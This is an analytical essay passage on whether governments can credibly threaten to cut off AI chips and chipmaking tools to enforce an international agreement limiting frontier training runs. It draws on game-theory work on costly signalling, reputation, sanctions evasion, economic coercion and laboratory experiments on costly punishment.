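In Fearon's version, leaders who make a public threat and then retreat suffer audience costs, meaning punishment by their own public or political rivals. His earlier article, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, has these costs rise for as long as the public confrontation continues, which lets each side learn whether the other would really fight. Audience costs may be weak in a dispute over chips, because voters might blame a leader for backing down, but carmakers without magnets and chip firms without customers would blame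 the leader for going ahead. A law with money attached seems more reliable than a speech, although the easier it is to repeal or waive, the less it binds a government.

Fearon's two main results are that leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never send one and then fail to respond to a challenge, and that they do better on average by tying their hands, despite a greater risk of war than with sinking costs. The equivalent risk for compute is that a government with 50 on deposit will carry out cutoffs it would otherwise have skipped, including against a target that never believed in the law or couldn't stop its own laboratories in time. Fearon finds the first result puzzling, since real governments sometimes bluff. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) offers one reason they might. Mobilising an army costs money immediately and improves the odds of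 winning, so it both sinks costs and ties hands, and in the paper's model of such mixed signals leaders can gain by bluffing.

Quek (2020) argues in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that Fearon's pair is also incomplete, and adds two more mechanisms. The first is instalment costs, which are fixed costs that a government commits itself to paying over the coming years, as the United States does by maintaining nuclear weapons at bases in Europe. Quek notes that the target may doubt that the later instalments will arrive. The second is reducible costs, which the government pays now and recovers, at least in part, if it carries out the threat. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy announced that the families of American personnel were leaving the base at Guantanamo. Their departure made the threat of war easier to believe because it reduced what the United States stood to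 lose in one, although it did nothing to help the country win.

Reducible costs suit an enforcer that fears retaliation. If spending 10 on a reserve of rare-earth magnets cut its losses in a cutoff from 40 to 15, the target in the earlier example would raise its estimate of p from 0.6 to 0.85. Lining up other buyers for the chips it sells to the target would work the same way. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a dissertation on crisis bargaining, defends such spending against Fearon's preference for tied hands, arguing that the investment still has value if deterrence fails. A forfeited deposit has no value to the enforcer in that case.

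### What a costly cutoff reveals

The more a cutoff would hurt the enforcer, the less likely it is, but the more the target learns if it happens. In the earlier example, the target thinks the enforcer's gain could be anything from 0 to 100. If the enforcer would lose 10 from a cutoff, the target puts the chance of one at 90 percent. When the cutoff comes, the target learns only that the gain is above 10, and its average estimate rises from 50 to 55. If the enforcer would lose 80, the target puts the chance at only 20 percent, so the threat fails to deter it. But if the enforcer goes ahead anyway, the target's average estimate rises to 90, and it will expect the enforcer to accept losses of up to 80 next time.

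In *Cheap Threats* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain applied this reasoning to American military threats. She argues that volunteer soldiers, drones, contractors and borrowed money have made using force such a small burden on the United States that threatening it no longer shows that the government cares much about the outcome. She counted 19 American attempts to force a change in another state's behaviour, and found that 55 percent of those made during the Cold War succeeded, compared with 25 percent of those made afterwards.

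Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, disputes both Chamberlain's count and the logic behind it. He thinks Chamberlain was wrong to count three Cold War cases as successes. In one of them, North Vietnam signed a peace agreement shortly after the United States bombed it to force a deal, but it had accepted nearly the same terms three months before it signed. Without those three, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 percent and the difference disappears. He also asks why anyone would doubt a threat that would do little harm to the country carrying it out. In his reading, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi believed that the United States would bomb them but doubted that it would accept the far greater harm to itself of a long ground war. In Libya's case, President Obama had publicly ruled one out.

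Sechser's objection seems right about the initial cutoff, since a target will readily believe in one that does the enforcer little harm. Chamberlain's point applies to what happens afterward. If a supplier stops shipments during a shortage, when other buyers are waiting, the target learns little about whether the supplier would keep them stopped through a slump or after retaliation had closed some factories. To show that it would sustain a cutoff, an enforcer would have to impose one when doing so hurts it.

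The reasoning has a gap, because a reluctant government that looks ahead might impose a painful cutoff to appear resolute.

### The chain store

The economist Reinhard Selten posed the problem with a chain store that has branches in, say, twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing store. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. Fighting in the first town looks sensible, since it might scare off the other nineteen rivals. But in the twentieth town the chain has no more rivals to deter, so it shares the market. Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore can't deter the last rival, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, as it did to each earlier year of an agreement with a known last year, so the chain never fights.

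Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that this is odd. Even if the chain had fought every rival so far, the next one would still expect it to share the market, because everybody knows the chain's true interests and knows that everybody else knows them.

Their answer, like that of Kreps and Wilson (1982) in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, is to add a little doubt about the chain's motives. The chain might enjoy price wars, or follow a fixed rule of always fighting. In the compute case, the target can't tell whether the enforcer is stubborn and will answer every violation with a cutoff, or reluctant and will act only when that serves its future interests. The chance that it is stubborn is small.

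Suppose for now, keeping the earlier numbers, that the target's compliance on each occasion is worth 50 to the enforcer, more than the 40 it loses from a cutoff. On the last occasion a reluctant enforcer never acts, so the target complies only if it thinks there is more than a 28 percent chance that the enforcer is stubborn. With two occasions left, a reluctant enforcer has a reason to act, because doing so makes it look stubborn. If the target starts out 10 percent sure that the enforcer is stubborn, then in equilibrium a reluctant enforcer answers a violation with a cutoff 29 percent of the time. The total chance of a cutoff is 36 percent, with 10 points from the stubborn kind and 26 from the reluctant kind. This is above 28 percent, so the target complies.

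Each additional occasion remaining multiplies the belief needed for deterrence by 0.28. With two occasions left, the target must be 7.7 percent sure that the enforcer is stubborn, with three 2.1 percent, and with six less than 0.1 percent. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the enforcer is stubborn would deter violations until only five occasions remained. In Kreps and Wilson's illustration, where the rival needs to be 50 percent sure on the last occasion, the same chance deters only while about ten or more occasions remain. But if the enforcer lets one violation pass, it reveals that it is reluctant, and every target violates from then on.

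The enforcer's reluctance is fully public only if every target knows about it and knows that the others do too. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that reputation can survive even if every target knows the enforcer is reluctant, provided each is unsure whether the others know. The enforcer might then act to impress the others.

### Whether a compute holder has enough future cases

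Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is more valuable the more often the enforcer can use it and the more weight the enforcer gives to the future. Kreps and Wilson get the same result for one target with many opportunities as for many targets with one each, so the number of occasions matters rather than the number of states. Reputation can therefore matter for compute even though few states can train a frontier model. An agreement with annual inspections has five occasions in five years, even if it binds a single target.

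Five occasions may be too few when the enforcer loses more from a cutoff than it gains from one act of compliance. The enforcer in the previous section lost 40 from a cutoff and gained 10 a year from compliance. Kreps and Wilson's model still gives deterrence if enough occasions lie ahead and the discount factor exceeds 1/(1 + a), where a is the gain from one act of compliance divided by the loss from one penalty. With 10 and 40 the threshold is 0.8, the same as for restoring a single target's compliance. At a discount factor of 0.9 the enforcer needs six years to recover its loss, so a chokepoint with five years left would not support the reputation. If four targets were watching and each one's compliance was worth 10 a year, two years would be enough. A compute holder can therefore expect a reputation for enforcement to deter violations if several capable states are under the same limit,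 inspections are frequent, and substitutes are still some years away.

For a reputation to carry over from one occasion to the next, the occasions also have to resemble each other. The chain store faces the same costs in every town, but a compute holder's losses from a cutoff depend on the target. The United States could cut off a small country that hosts a few data centres with very little harm to itself, so a reluctant government would do it as readily as a stubborn one. China would learn almost nothing from that about whether the United States would cut off China. Earlier disputes between the two countries would mostly be better evidence.

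Against a target of that size, each side would also be unsure whether the other would give in. Kreps and Wilson's second model adds a chance that the rival is stubborn too and will keep entering whatever the chain does. Each side then has a reputation to protect, and both may keep fighting even when it is almost certain from the start that both will lose money in the short run. In each round, a player who isn't actually stubborn gives in with a small probability and otherwise holds out. A cutoff between two large powers could likewise last a long time, even if both were rational, because neither would want to give in first.

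Much of the theory relies on reputation without checking that there will be enough later occasions for it to matter. *Sanctions as revelation regimes* (Verdier 2008) models a powerful state that doesn't know how much its target would lose by complying. It assumes that the state's threats and promises are credible because the state will face many later targets. That is reasonable for a great power sanctioning small states over many decades, but it would be a large assumption for a chokepoint that may be gone in ten years.

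### Leaving something to chance

An enforcer that needs the target to expect a cutoff with 28 percent probability could threaten a 28 percent chance of a cutoff instead of a certain one. This reduces its expected loss if the threat fails. Threats sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to their size, because the target has misunderstood, can't control its own people, or wants the prize far more than anyone supposed. Suppose an enforcer gains 10 from compliance and would lose 40 from a cutoff a year later, or 36 in today's terms. Threatening a certain cutoff is worthwhile only if the chance of such a failure is below 22 percent. If the enforcer threatens a 28 percent chance of a cutoff, its expected loss after a failure is only 10, and the threat is worthwhile up to a failure rate of about half.

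This arithmetic comes from Schelling, who notes that it treats the risk of failure as independent of the threat. If targets differ in how much they want to break the rules, a smaller threat deters fewer of them.

He also points out that a fractional chance of a large penalty is roughly equivalent to a certain penalty of that fraction of the size. Those who threaten nuclear war have to rely on risk because they can't divide the war into smaller penalties, but an enforcer can shorten a chip cutoff. If the harm grew in proportion to the length, a certain cutoff of a little over three months would deter this target as well as a 28 percent chance of a year-long one. But the enforcer would still have to choose to impose the short cutoff, and in a single round it would refuse if that meant losing even 1.

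Chance can help with that problem if it takes the choice partly out of the enforcer's hands. If a government only says it *may* act, the target is likely to guess that it won't. The kind of threat Schelling describes works because "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control." He gives the example of a person in a rowing boat who can't credibly threaten to drown both passengers, but can rock the boat and risk capsizing it. In the Cold War, the risk that neither side fully controlled was that panic or misunderstanding would turn a small war into a large one.

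For compute, it would have to come from institutions. The Dutch government might withdraw ASML's export licences after a violation even if Washington preferred to wait. A court might order a ministry to apply the law as written, or a supplier's lawyers might stop shipments for fear of prosecution. Each of these could cause a cutoff that the leading enforcer wouldn't have chosen, and their combined probability might well reach 28 percent. But nobody could calculate the figure, and a target that wanted to violate the rules would be tempted to guess low.

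Schelling adds that an unpunished violation needn't discredit a threat of this kind, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. That holds only if the target can see that it escaped punishment by luck. When a committee of officials decides to do nothing, the target will more likely conclude that they are reluctant to carry out the threat.

Risk that builds up over time suits a violation that the enforcer wants to stop midway. If each week of a forbidden training run carried a 5 percent chance of a full cutoff, the cumulative chance would pass 28 percent in the seventh week and reach 40 percent by the tenth. The target could end the danger at any point by stopping the run. Schelling warns against setting the weekly risk too high, because the enforcer also bears that risk, even before the target has had time to give way.

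### Promising to spare a target that complies

The enforcer might also cut off a target that complies, a risk the comparison so far has left out. If q is the chance of a cutoff after compliance, violating raises the target's expected loss by only 54(p − q), and the threat deters it if p − q is above 0.28. A target can therefore find the threat highly credible and still violate, for example if it expects a cutoff with 90 percent probability after a violation and 70 percent after compliance.

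Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that scholars have neglected assurance, the promise not to punish a target that complies. They say that whether a target believes this promise depends on the enforcer's power and reputation for restraint. Most theory takes assurance for granted. Pauly (2025) explains in *The Art of Coercion* that this is because punishing also hurts the enforcer, so it has no reason to punish once it has what it wanted. On this view, the self-harm that weakens the threat also makes the promise believable.

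A credible threat to cut off compute can fail to deter violations when the enforcer benefits from the cutoff itself. Stopping chip deliveries to a rival slows its military and commercial progress, which a government may value whether or not the rival has broken a safety rule. Suppose a cutoff does the enforcer 40 units of harm, and enforcing the rule after a violation is worth 30 to it. If slowing the rival is worth 5, the enforcer won't act even after a violation, because the total benefit of 35 is less than 40. If slowing the rival is worth 20, the enforcer will act after a violation and hold back otherwise, which is what deterrence requires. If slowing the rival is worth 45, the enforcer will cut it off in any case, so the threat gives the rival no reason to comply.

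The harm to the enforcer therefore has to exceed what it gains by slowing the target, but by less than the value of enforcing the rules. If an enforcer made itself immune to retaliation and found other buyers for every chip, its threat to cut off China would be more believable, but its promise to keep supplying a compliant China would be less believable. Steps that strengthen a threat weaken the matching promise, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. He finds that American National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

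China would have particular reason to suspect that a demand for compliance was a pretext, since the United States has restricted its chip supply for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Verdier's model includes this possibility as a sham offer, which the enforcer makes expecting the target to refuse. War on the Rocks observed a similar difficulty with Western sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, where after so much punishment it was hard to promise convincingly that a Russian concession would end it.

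Pauly gives three reasons why targets fear punishment after they comply, each with a remedy. The enforcer may have several demands and use the same penalty for all of them. For compute, the remedy would be to reserve part of the chip supply for the safety agreement and promise not to restrict it over trade or human rights. The target may also face several possible punishers, so that satisfying one doesn't stop another. An American president would have to show that Congress and the allies whose firms make the machines would go along. And a target that concedes may reveal misdeeds that the enforcer didn't know about, which invites new demands. It has less to fear if inspectors have already shown it what they know. Besides detecting violations, a verification regime could reduce this fear, because a state whose data centres are already on the record reveals little by shutting one down.

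An enforcer can also make its promise not to cut off a compliant target more credible by posting a deposit, which it forfeits if it stops deliveries without an inspector's finding. In the example where the enforcer gains 45 from slowing the rival and loses 40 from the cutoff, it comes out 5 ahead by breaking its promise. A deposit of 10 would be enough to make it keep the promise, and it would still act after a genuine violation. The deposit can be small when the gain from slowing the rival is close to the loss from the cutoff. If slowing the rival were worth 200, the deposit would have to be more than 160, and the rival would have to believe that somebody could collect it.

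## Models in which firms evade and targets find substitutes

In the models so far, the enforcer is a single actor that decides on a cutoff and carries it out, and the target waits passively. In practice, a government would have to order a firm to stop selling, and the firm might prefer to keep selling. A target government that fears a cutoff can also spend years making itself less vulnerable. Both complications weaken the threat and matter most when the enforcer's firms are close to a monopoly.

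### The firm that has to stop selling

*When Are Sanctions Effective?* (Bapat and Kwon 2015) models three players: the enforcer, the target, and a firm in the enforcer's country that sells to the target. The two governments disagree over some policy. If the target won't give way, the enforcer can ban the trade and choose how much effort to put into policing the ban. The firm either suspends its trade or evades the ban. Foreign competitors are ready to take over any customers the firm abandons, so strict policing also damages the competitive position of the enforcer's own firm.

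A simplified version shows where the threat works. Let the disputed policy be worth 1 to the target. Ω is the value of the whole market to the target on the same scale, or what it would lose if every supplier left. Giving in also harms the target's leaders at home, and d_T stands for that harm. If the enforcer's firm holds a share m of the market and really does leave, the target loses mΩ, while giving in costs it 1 + d_T. It therefore gives in only if

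mΩ > 1 + d_T, which means m > (1 + d_T)/Ω.

This is the lower cutpoint. With d_T = 0.2 and Ω = 2, the firm needs more than 60 percent of the market for its departure to move the target. If the market were worth twice as much to the target, 30 percent would be enough. If Ω were only 1.1, the cutpoint would be above 1, and even a monopolist's departure would not move the target.

The firm compares what it earns in the target's market with what it risks by evading. Suppose a supplier with the whole market would earn 10 a year, and a firm caught evading pays a fine of 12. With 60 percent of the market the firm earns 6, so it stops selling only if the chance of getting caught is at least 50 percent. With 90 percent it earns 9, and the chance has to be at least 75 percent. Suppose also that each ten percentage points added to that chance cost the government 1, and that the target's compliance is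 worth 6 to the government. The government will pay to raise the chance to at most 60 percent, which is enough to stop a firm with up to 72 percent of the market.

With these numbers, the threat works only for market shares between 60 and 72 percent. The range shrinks if the government also minds losing business to foreign competitors. If the government counts a tenth of the firm's lost earnings as its own loss, the upper limit falls to 64 percent, and if it counts a fifth, the threat doesn't work at any market share.

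Bapat and Kwon's full game leads to the same paradox. Sanctions are most likely to succeed when the firm has a moderate share of the target's market. A firm with a small share doesn't hurt the target enough by leaving, while one with a very large share finds the trade so lucrative that it is inclined to evade the sanctions, and the government is reluctant to stop it. Fishman's first test for a chokepoint covers only what the target would lose, so by that test more dominance is always better.

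Bapat and Kwon also find that governments are likely to impose sanctions only when conditions do not favour success, so these are the sanctions we tend to see. When the firm's share is in the effective range, the target can expect a real loss of supply and has reason to settle before sanctions are imposed. Outside that range, the target has less to fear and holds out, and the government may then impose a ban it does not intend to enforce strictly.

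They test the model on TIES, a data set of sanctions threatened and imposed between 1971 and 2000. The second result makes the first difficult to test, because the cases in which market share had its effect should mostly have ended at the threat stage, so a sample of imposed sanctions would contain few of them. The argument also depends on how hard officials looked for evasion and how much trade continued in secret, and records of this kind contain little information about either. The sample ends long before anyone sold AI chips in quantity. The paradox is better supported by reasoning about incentives than by measurement, and it is not a sound basis for estimating the market share at which a chip cutoff would stop working.

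### Would a dominant chip designer evade?

Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, which would put it above the upper limit in the example. But the example assumed a fine only slightly larger than the firm's earnings from the target. A large listed company that secretly broke an export ban could lose government contracts and export licences for other countries, and its executives could go to prison. If it earns 9 from the target's market and stands to lose 90, a 10 percent chance of getting caught is enough to make it stop.

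There is some evidence that large firms mostly obey. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) describes using language models to read companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports. Western firms largely reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. No executive would admit to smuggling on an earnings call, so these reports can't show that evasion is rare, but they suggest that the firms saw nothing to gain from open defiance.

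Intermediaries have much less to lose. A small trading company might buy chips legally in one country and resell them in another. Its losses if caught are limited because its owners can close it and start a new one. If a shipment earns it 2 and the most it can lose is 3, officials have to catch two shipments in three to deter it. By the time the chips are resold, the chip designer has been paid and has broken no law, so it has little commercial reason to ask where they went. A government can change this by making the designer responsible for its customers' customers, but that reopens the dispute over how strict the rules should be. Resale is a smaller worry for lithography, because ASML builds few of its most advanced machines and services them itself, so a missing one would be hard to hide.

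Instead of evading the cutoff, a dominant firm can legally lobby against it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that firms with market power can afford political influence and have good reason to want it. In the example, a firm that would lose 9 from a cutoff would gain by spending anything less than 9 to prevent one, and it could spend the money years before any cutoff, lobbying over the wording of the law. The paradox therefore holds even if the firm never breaks a rule, because the more it sells to the target, the harder it will lobby.

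Lobbying may weaken the threat more than evasion does. When the enforcer's largest companies argue publicly against a cutoff, the target can conclude that one is less likely, whereas it can't be sure in advance how many chips smugglers would get through.

The assumption that competitors are ready to step in also fits chips badly. Huawei's output is still tiny beside Nvidia's, so most customers cut off from Nvidia would at first have no other supplier. In a short cutoff, Nvidia would lose sales but not necessarily customers, which makes a near-monopoly easier for its government to restrain than a firm with strong rivals. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that replacing a chip can mean rewriting software and retraining engineers, even when a similar chip exists. These costs keep customers with Nvidia now, but if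 a long cutoff led them to switch, the same costs would discourage them from coming back.

Firms may exaggerate the lasting damage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a 2024 study of thirty firms by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found that the American chip controls had not harmed innovation. The study covers only the first couple of years, when the controls left much of the trade with China open.

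### Targets that prepare in advance

*Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) starts from the economist Albert Hirschman's argument, made in the 1940s, that a country's dependence on a trade relation is determined by how easily it could find other buyers and sellers if the relation were cut. A government that expects threats can reduce this dependence beforehand. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger study how much it will do so in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026).

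In their basic model a dominant power supplies an input that firms all over the world use. Their example is financial services such as payment systems. The input becomes more productive as more firms worldwide adopt it, while each country's home-grown alternative improves only with use at home. Events then follow a fixed order:

1. Each government taxes or subsidises the two inputs, and can't revise this later.
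2. The dominant power presents each foreign firm with a demand, for money or for a change in what it buys, and threatens to cut off any firm that refuses.
3. The firms accept or refuse, and produce.

Let V be a firm's profit with the foreign input and V° its profit without it. The firm accepts a demand that costs it T as long as V − T ≥ V°, so the dominant power raises T to V − V°, which leaves the firm with V° whether it accepts or refuses. The firm's government anticipates that the dominant power will take the whole benefit of the foreign input, and therefore cares only about V°. Because any use of the foreign input lowers V° by taking business away from the home alternative, the government's best policy is to ban the foreign input and subsidise the home one. Every other country reasons in the same way, which leaves the dominant power with no one to threaten.

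Suppose a country's AI industry would be worth 100 with foreign chips, 40 if it relied on them and then lost them, and 60 if the country had shut them out from the start and built up its own chipmakers. Once the country relies on foreign chips, the supplier can threaten to cut them off and demand 60, leaving the country with 40. The country therefore prefers to shut them out and keep 60. The supplier then gets nothing, and the industry is worth 40 less than it would be with foreign chips. If the supplier could commit to never demanding more than 30, the country would buy the chips and keep 70, and the supplier would get 30.

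Clayton and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a dominant power commits itself to taking a small enough fixed fraction of V, both it and the countries it deals with do better than if it makes no such commitment. They suggest that bodies such as the World Trade Organization have worked partly as commitments of this kind, by which powerful states kept other countries in an economic system that the powerful states dominated.

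For a compute agreement, T is what the target gives up by complying. If the target gives up 15 by respecting a limit on training, it keeps 85, and the limit alone gives it no reason to shut out foreign chips. It does have a reason if it expects the enforcer to use the same threat later over tariffs, Taiwan or human rights, until the demands add up to 60. Restricting the cutoff clause to listed violations would therefore slow substitution and reassure a target that complies.

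In the basic model, targets separate completely from the dominant power, which is an extreme case. In the general version, they move away from it without necessarily leaving altogether. Targets gain nothing by preparing if prices are fixed and no industry becomes more productive through wider use. Chips are far from this exception, because software and manufacturing experience build up with use, so a country that buys abroad weakens its own industry.

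A more serious limit for the question of credibility is that the theory leaves out self-harm. It treats each threatened firm as so small that cutting it off doesn't hurt the dominant power, and it assumes every threat is believed. This is roughly right for one AI company that rents its computing power abroad, but plainly wrong for China. In another paper, Clayton and colleagues compare threats against firms with threats against governments. A firm considers only its own losses, not its country's, and the dominant power can exploit this. Threatening the government gives up some of that advantage but can reach firms the dominant power can't pressure directly. An enforcer might therefore start with only the laboratory that broke the training limit. That would keep the self-harm small, provided the laboratory couldn't get chips from the country's other customers.

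*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) does include the cost to the coercing side. In its model a trade crisis puts political pressure on both governments, and they bargain their way out. The concession that ends the crisis is worth

x = ½(L_i − L_j),

where L_i is the pressure on the target and L_j the pressure on the enforcer. If these are 60 and 20, the enforcer gets a concession worth 20. If the target has built up a stockpile that reduces its pressure to 40, the concession falls to 10. At 20 it is zero, although the target is still suffering. So the target doesn't need to become self-sufficient. It only needs to bring its own pain down to the enforcer's, and the more a cutoff hurts the enforcer, the sooner it gets there. A public that is proud of holding out has the same effect as a stockpile, because in the model it lets leaders tolerate part of the shortage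 without coming under pressure.

### How small a substitute is enough

How much preparation a target needs depends heavily on how close the enforcer is to full control. In Clayton and colleagues' model, when a dominant power withdraws its share ω of an imported input, the effective price of importing that input goes up by a factor of

(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1)),

where σ measures how easily buyers can switch between foreign suppliers. They set σ at 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and at 6 for goods and other services. These values give the following price increases:

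| Share of imports the enforcer controls | Hard to replace (σ = 1.78) | Easy to replace (σ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47 times | 1.8 times |
| 85% | 11 times | 1.5 times |
| 75% | 6 times | 1.3 times |

When suppliers are hard to replace, the first ten points of lost market share remove most of the effect, and the next ten remove much less. The figures cover only imports, so they overstate the harm to a target that also makes its own chips. There is no estimate of σ for AI chips, but in the first year or two of a cutoff they probably belong nearer the left-hand column.

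Russia is the main example in Clayton and colleagues' article for the International Monetary Fund. After seizing Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps to explain why the sweeping financial sanctions imposed after 2022 had a rather muted effect. They conclude that a medium-sized economy can withstand much of the pressure a dominant power can exert if another provider has 10 percent of the market.

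That figure probably doesn't carry over to chips. A working payment system can add users at little cost, whereas a chipmaker with 10 percent of the market has to build factories before it can serve more customers. The model also lets buyers rearrange their purchases freely after a cutoff, and the paper lists the time needed to build capacity as something still to be added. A state that wants to train frontier models also needs about as much computing power as its rivals have. A small alternative supply might keep its hospitals and banks running on older AI systems but leave it far behind in the race the agreement is about.

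### Using leverage now or keeping it

If targets will prepare anyway, an enforcer's leverage weakens over time, which is a reason to use it early. But using it also makes targets prepare faster. The Signal's *An age of coercion* (2026) reports that after China announced sweeping controls on rare earths in 2025, one in three members surveyed by the European Union's chamber of commerce in China said they were looking to move their sourcing elsewhere. Looking for new suppliers is easier than switching to them, but Europe's purchases of Russian gas show how fast buyers can switch once they decide to. Russia's share of the European Union's gas imports fell from 45 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2025, or by about a third each year, according to the IMF (2026). The switch raised Europe's energy prices and slowed its growth.

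Suppose a one-year chip cutoff would do 100 units of damage to the target today, and the target complies as long as the damage would exceed 50. If the enforcer keeps the cutoff in reserve, the target's preparations reduce the damage by 10 percent a year, and the threat works for seven years. Once the enforcer has used it, the damage shrinks by 30 percent a year. A cutoff in the first year leaves a threat of 70 in the second and 49 in the third, which is too little, so the enforcer loses five years of deterrence. If each year of compliance is worth 10 to the enforcer and the cutoff does it 40 units of other harm, the full cost is 90. Ignoring discounting, the cost changes with the date as follows:

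| Year of the cutoff | Damage to the target | Years of deterrence lost | Full cost to the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 5 | 90 |
| Third | 81 | 3 | 70 |
| Fifth | 66 | 2 | 60 |
| Seventh | 53 | 0 | 40 |

Over time, a cutoff hurts both the enforcer and the target less. An enforcer that gained 65 from punishing a violation would let one pass in the first or third year but punish one in the fifth. A target that worked this out would break the rules early, when a cutoff would hurt it most but be least likely to happen.

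But this calculation assumes that an enforcer that lets a violation pass keeps its threat. In the reputation models it doesn't, because the target learns that the enforcer is reluctant and goes on violating. The enforcer then loses the later years of deterrence whether it acts or not, so they don't affect its choice. It loses 40 from the cutoff in any year, so it should act in the first. Saving leverage is a poor reason to ignore an open violation, though it makes sense before anyone has broken the agreement, when the alternative is to spend that leverage on a trade dispute or on slowing a rival down.

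Restraint also benefits the enforcer only if it slows the target's preparations. Suppose the damage would shrink by 25 percent a year even if the enforcer never used the cutoff. The threat would then last three years instead of seven, and a cutoff in the first year would sacrifice only one year of deterrence, for a full cost of 50. An enforcer that valued slowing its rival at 60 would hold back at a full cost of 90 but cut off supply at 50. The benefit of restraint depends on how much faster the damage shrinks after a cutoff than without one, so the enforcer gains nothing by waiting if the target is already building substitutes as fast as it can.

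In Clayton and colleagues' theory, a dominant power may also want to sell its input cheaply, even at the expense of its export earnings, because low prices discourage other countries from developing their own. An enforcer that did this with chips would keep its leverage for longer, but it would also supply the computing power for the training runs that the agreement is supposed to limit. It could partly avoid this problem by renting out capacity in its own data centres instead of selling chips, since it can't switch off chips it has sold. Customers would have to accept that dependence, and the ones most likely to break the rules have the most reason to refuse.

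## Laboratory and survey experiments on costly punishment

In the one-round model, an enforcer that would lose by imposing a penalty lets the violation pass. Since the early 1990s, economists have run laboratory experiments that put people in this position with real money at stake, and many participants punish anyway.

### Paying to punish strangers

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens per round. Players could keep their tokens or put them into a common project. For each token contributed, the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. Contributing a token therefore earned the group 1.6 tokens but left the contributor 0.6 worse off, so a player who cared only about money would contribute nothing.

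The 112 students played ten rounds of this game and ten rounds of a version with a second stage, in which they saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the victim's income from the round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30. Everyone knew which round was the last.

In some of Fehr and Gächter's sessions, the computer reshuffled the groups every round, so a punisher had almost no chance of meeting the same player again. Average contributions still rose from 3.7 tokens without punishment to 11.5 with it. In groups that stayed together, contributions rose from 7.5 to 17.0, and in the last round 82.5 percent of players contributed everything they had. Fehr and Gächter also ran sessions in which nobody met anyone twice, and the results were much the same. Some players punished even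 in the final round.

Players mostly punished those who gave less than the rest. In the fixed groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of their income for the round. Punished players in these groups gave more in the next round in 89 percent of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average.

Fehr and Gächter think the punishers acted out of anger. They asked 33 other people to imagine meeting a player who had given 2 when the rest gave between 14 and 18, and the median anger rating was 6 out of 7. When the same people imagined being the free rider, they expected even more anger from the others, with a median of 7. That expectation may make the threat credible. Contributions jumped as soon as the punishment stage began, before anyone had punished, and fell as soon as it ended.

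Groups had to carry out some punishments before the threat of punishment raised their earnings. In the first round, groups with punishment earned about 40 percent less than groups without it. Groups with fixed membership overtook those without punishment in the fourth round, but reshuffled groups did so only in the ninth. A compute agreement would have trouble getting through a similar learning period, because each punishment would mean actually cutting off compute.

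### What happens when punishing gets cheaper

*A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments* (Nikiforakis and Normann, 2005) varied how much damage a player could do for each unit spent, which is close to varying how much a threat would hurt the target relative to the enforcer. The 120 participants played the same contribution game in fixed groups of four for ten rounds, with 24 people in each version.

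| Damage per unit spent | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average income per round | Units the 24 players spent on punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.7 | 22.8 | – |
| 1 | 8.1 | 22.3 | 300 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 23.9 | 256 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 26.2 | 202 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 28.1 | 102 |

When punishing hurt both sides equally, contributions declined over the ten rounds and groups earned slightly less than groups that couldn't punish at all. Contributions rose and groups ended up clearly better off only when each unit the punisher gave up took at least three from the target. Nikiforakis and Normann point out that earlier experiments fit this pattern, since one with equal damage found no significant effect on cooperation and one with a three-to-one ratio found a significant effect.

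The threat weakens gradually as it becomes more expensive to carry out, which fits Eaton and Engers's repeated game better than the one-round game. Players spent least on punishment where it was most powerful, because few free riders were left to punish. An enforcer with a strong chokepoint might likewise lose less in total than an enforcer with a weak one.

The last round is the clearest test of willingness to punish at a loss, because punishment could no longer improve anyone's later behaviour. At a ratio of one, 2 of the 24 players punished someone. At a ratio of four, 9 of the 24 did, although they faced far less free riding.

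A much larger experiment makes the price of punishment look less important. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game at once, across 360 conditions. Punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had. On average, though, players lost more by punishing and being punished than they gained from the extra contributions. Group earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is no cooperation and 1 is full cooperation. The effect of punishment on earnings ranged from a 44 percent cut to a 43 percent increase, depending on the setting.

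Damage per coin spent was the least useful feature for predicting how groups would fare under punishment. Whether players could talk to each other mattered more than three times as much as any other feature, and longer games made punishment work better only when players could talk. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets a group agree on what it expects and who will punish, but they didn't test this.

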